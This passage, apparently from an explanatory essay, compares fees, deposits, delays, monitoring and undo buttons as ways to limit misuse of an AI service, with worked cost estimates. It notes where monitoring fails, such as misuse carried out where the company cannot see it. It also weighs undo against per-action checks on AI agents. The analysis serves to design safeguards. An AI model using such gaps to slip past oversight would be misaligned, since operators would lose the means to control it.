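If a 10-cent fee had the same effect on users as the 10-cent delay, the $97,902 paid by benign users who continued would go to the company instead of being wasted. The only remaining loss would be the $19,980 from those who gave up, so the break-even harm for all requests would fall from about $590 to about $100. Collection costs would raise that figure somewhat.

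A fee therefore works better than a delay when benign users can easily pay and harmful users expect to earn little per request, as spammers do. Yang and colleagues note that prices can fail when willingness to pay differs from social value, as with the criminal and the student. A delay may work better against someone acting in anger, because it gives them time to calm down and a 10-cent fee does not.

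A refundable deposit can cost harmful users more than benign ones. Suppose each user deposits $100 and loses it if the company finds misuse. If the company detects 30% of harmful requests and wrongly penalises one benign request in 10,000, a harmful request costs $30 on average and a benign one costs a cent. The benign user also gives up interest on the deposit, about 42 cents a month at 5% a year.

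A deposit works better than a delay when the company can detect misuse reliably and users have $100 to spare. It fails if misuse happens where the company can't see it, as when a user copies a phishing message into another program. To deter a criminal who values an intrusion at $500, the deposit would have to be about $1,700, which would exclude most students. The company should also give forfeited deposits to someone else, so that it does not profit from false accusations.

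### Monitoring and undo

Monitoring lets benign users get their answers immediately, while the company looks for misuse afterwards. In the filtered example, reviewing all 10,790 flagged requests at $1 each would cost about $13.50 for each of the 800 harmful ones found. The delay costs less, at $7.40 per prevented act, and under monitoring the harmful user already has the answer by the time the request is found. But if closing each harmful user's account prevented five further harmful acts, monitoring would cost $2.70 per prevented act.

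Monitoring therefore works better than friction against people who misuse a service repeatedly and cannot easily open new accounts. Friction or refusal is better when a single answer could do great harm. Monitoring also reduces the privacy of the 9,990 benign users whom the filter flagged, because reviewers read their conversations. The calculation leaves out this harm.

An undo button is often the best way to handle an AI agent's mistakes. Checking 1,000 actions at ten seconds each costs a user about $83 of time, as in the earlier example. If one of those actions is a mistake, and reversing it takes $5 of effort, undo costs only that $5. Undo also doesn't require the user to stay alert through 1,000 prompts.

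Undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time and can reverse all of its effects. A short hold before an irreversible action, such as sending a password to a stranger, could give the user a chance to cancel. It would not stop a harmful user, who wants the action to go ahead.
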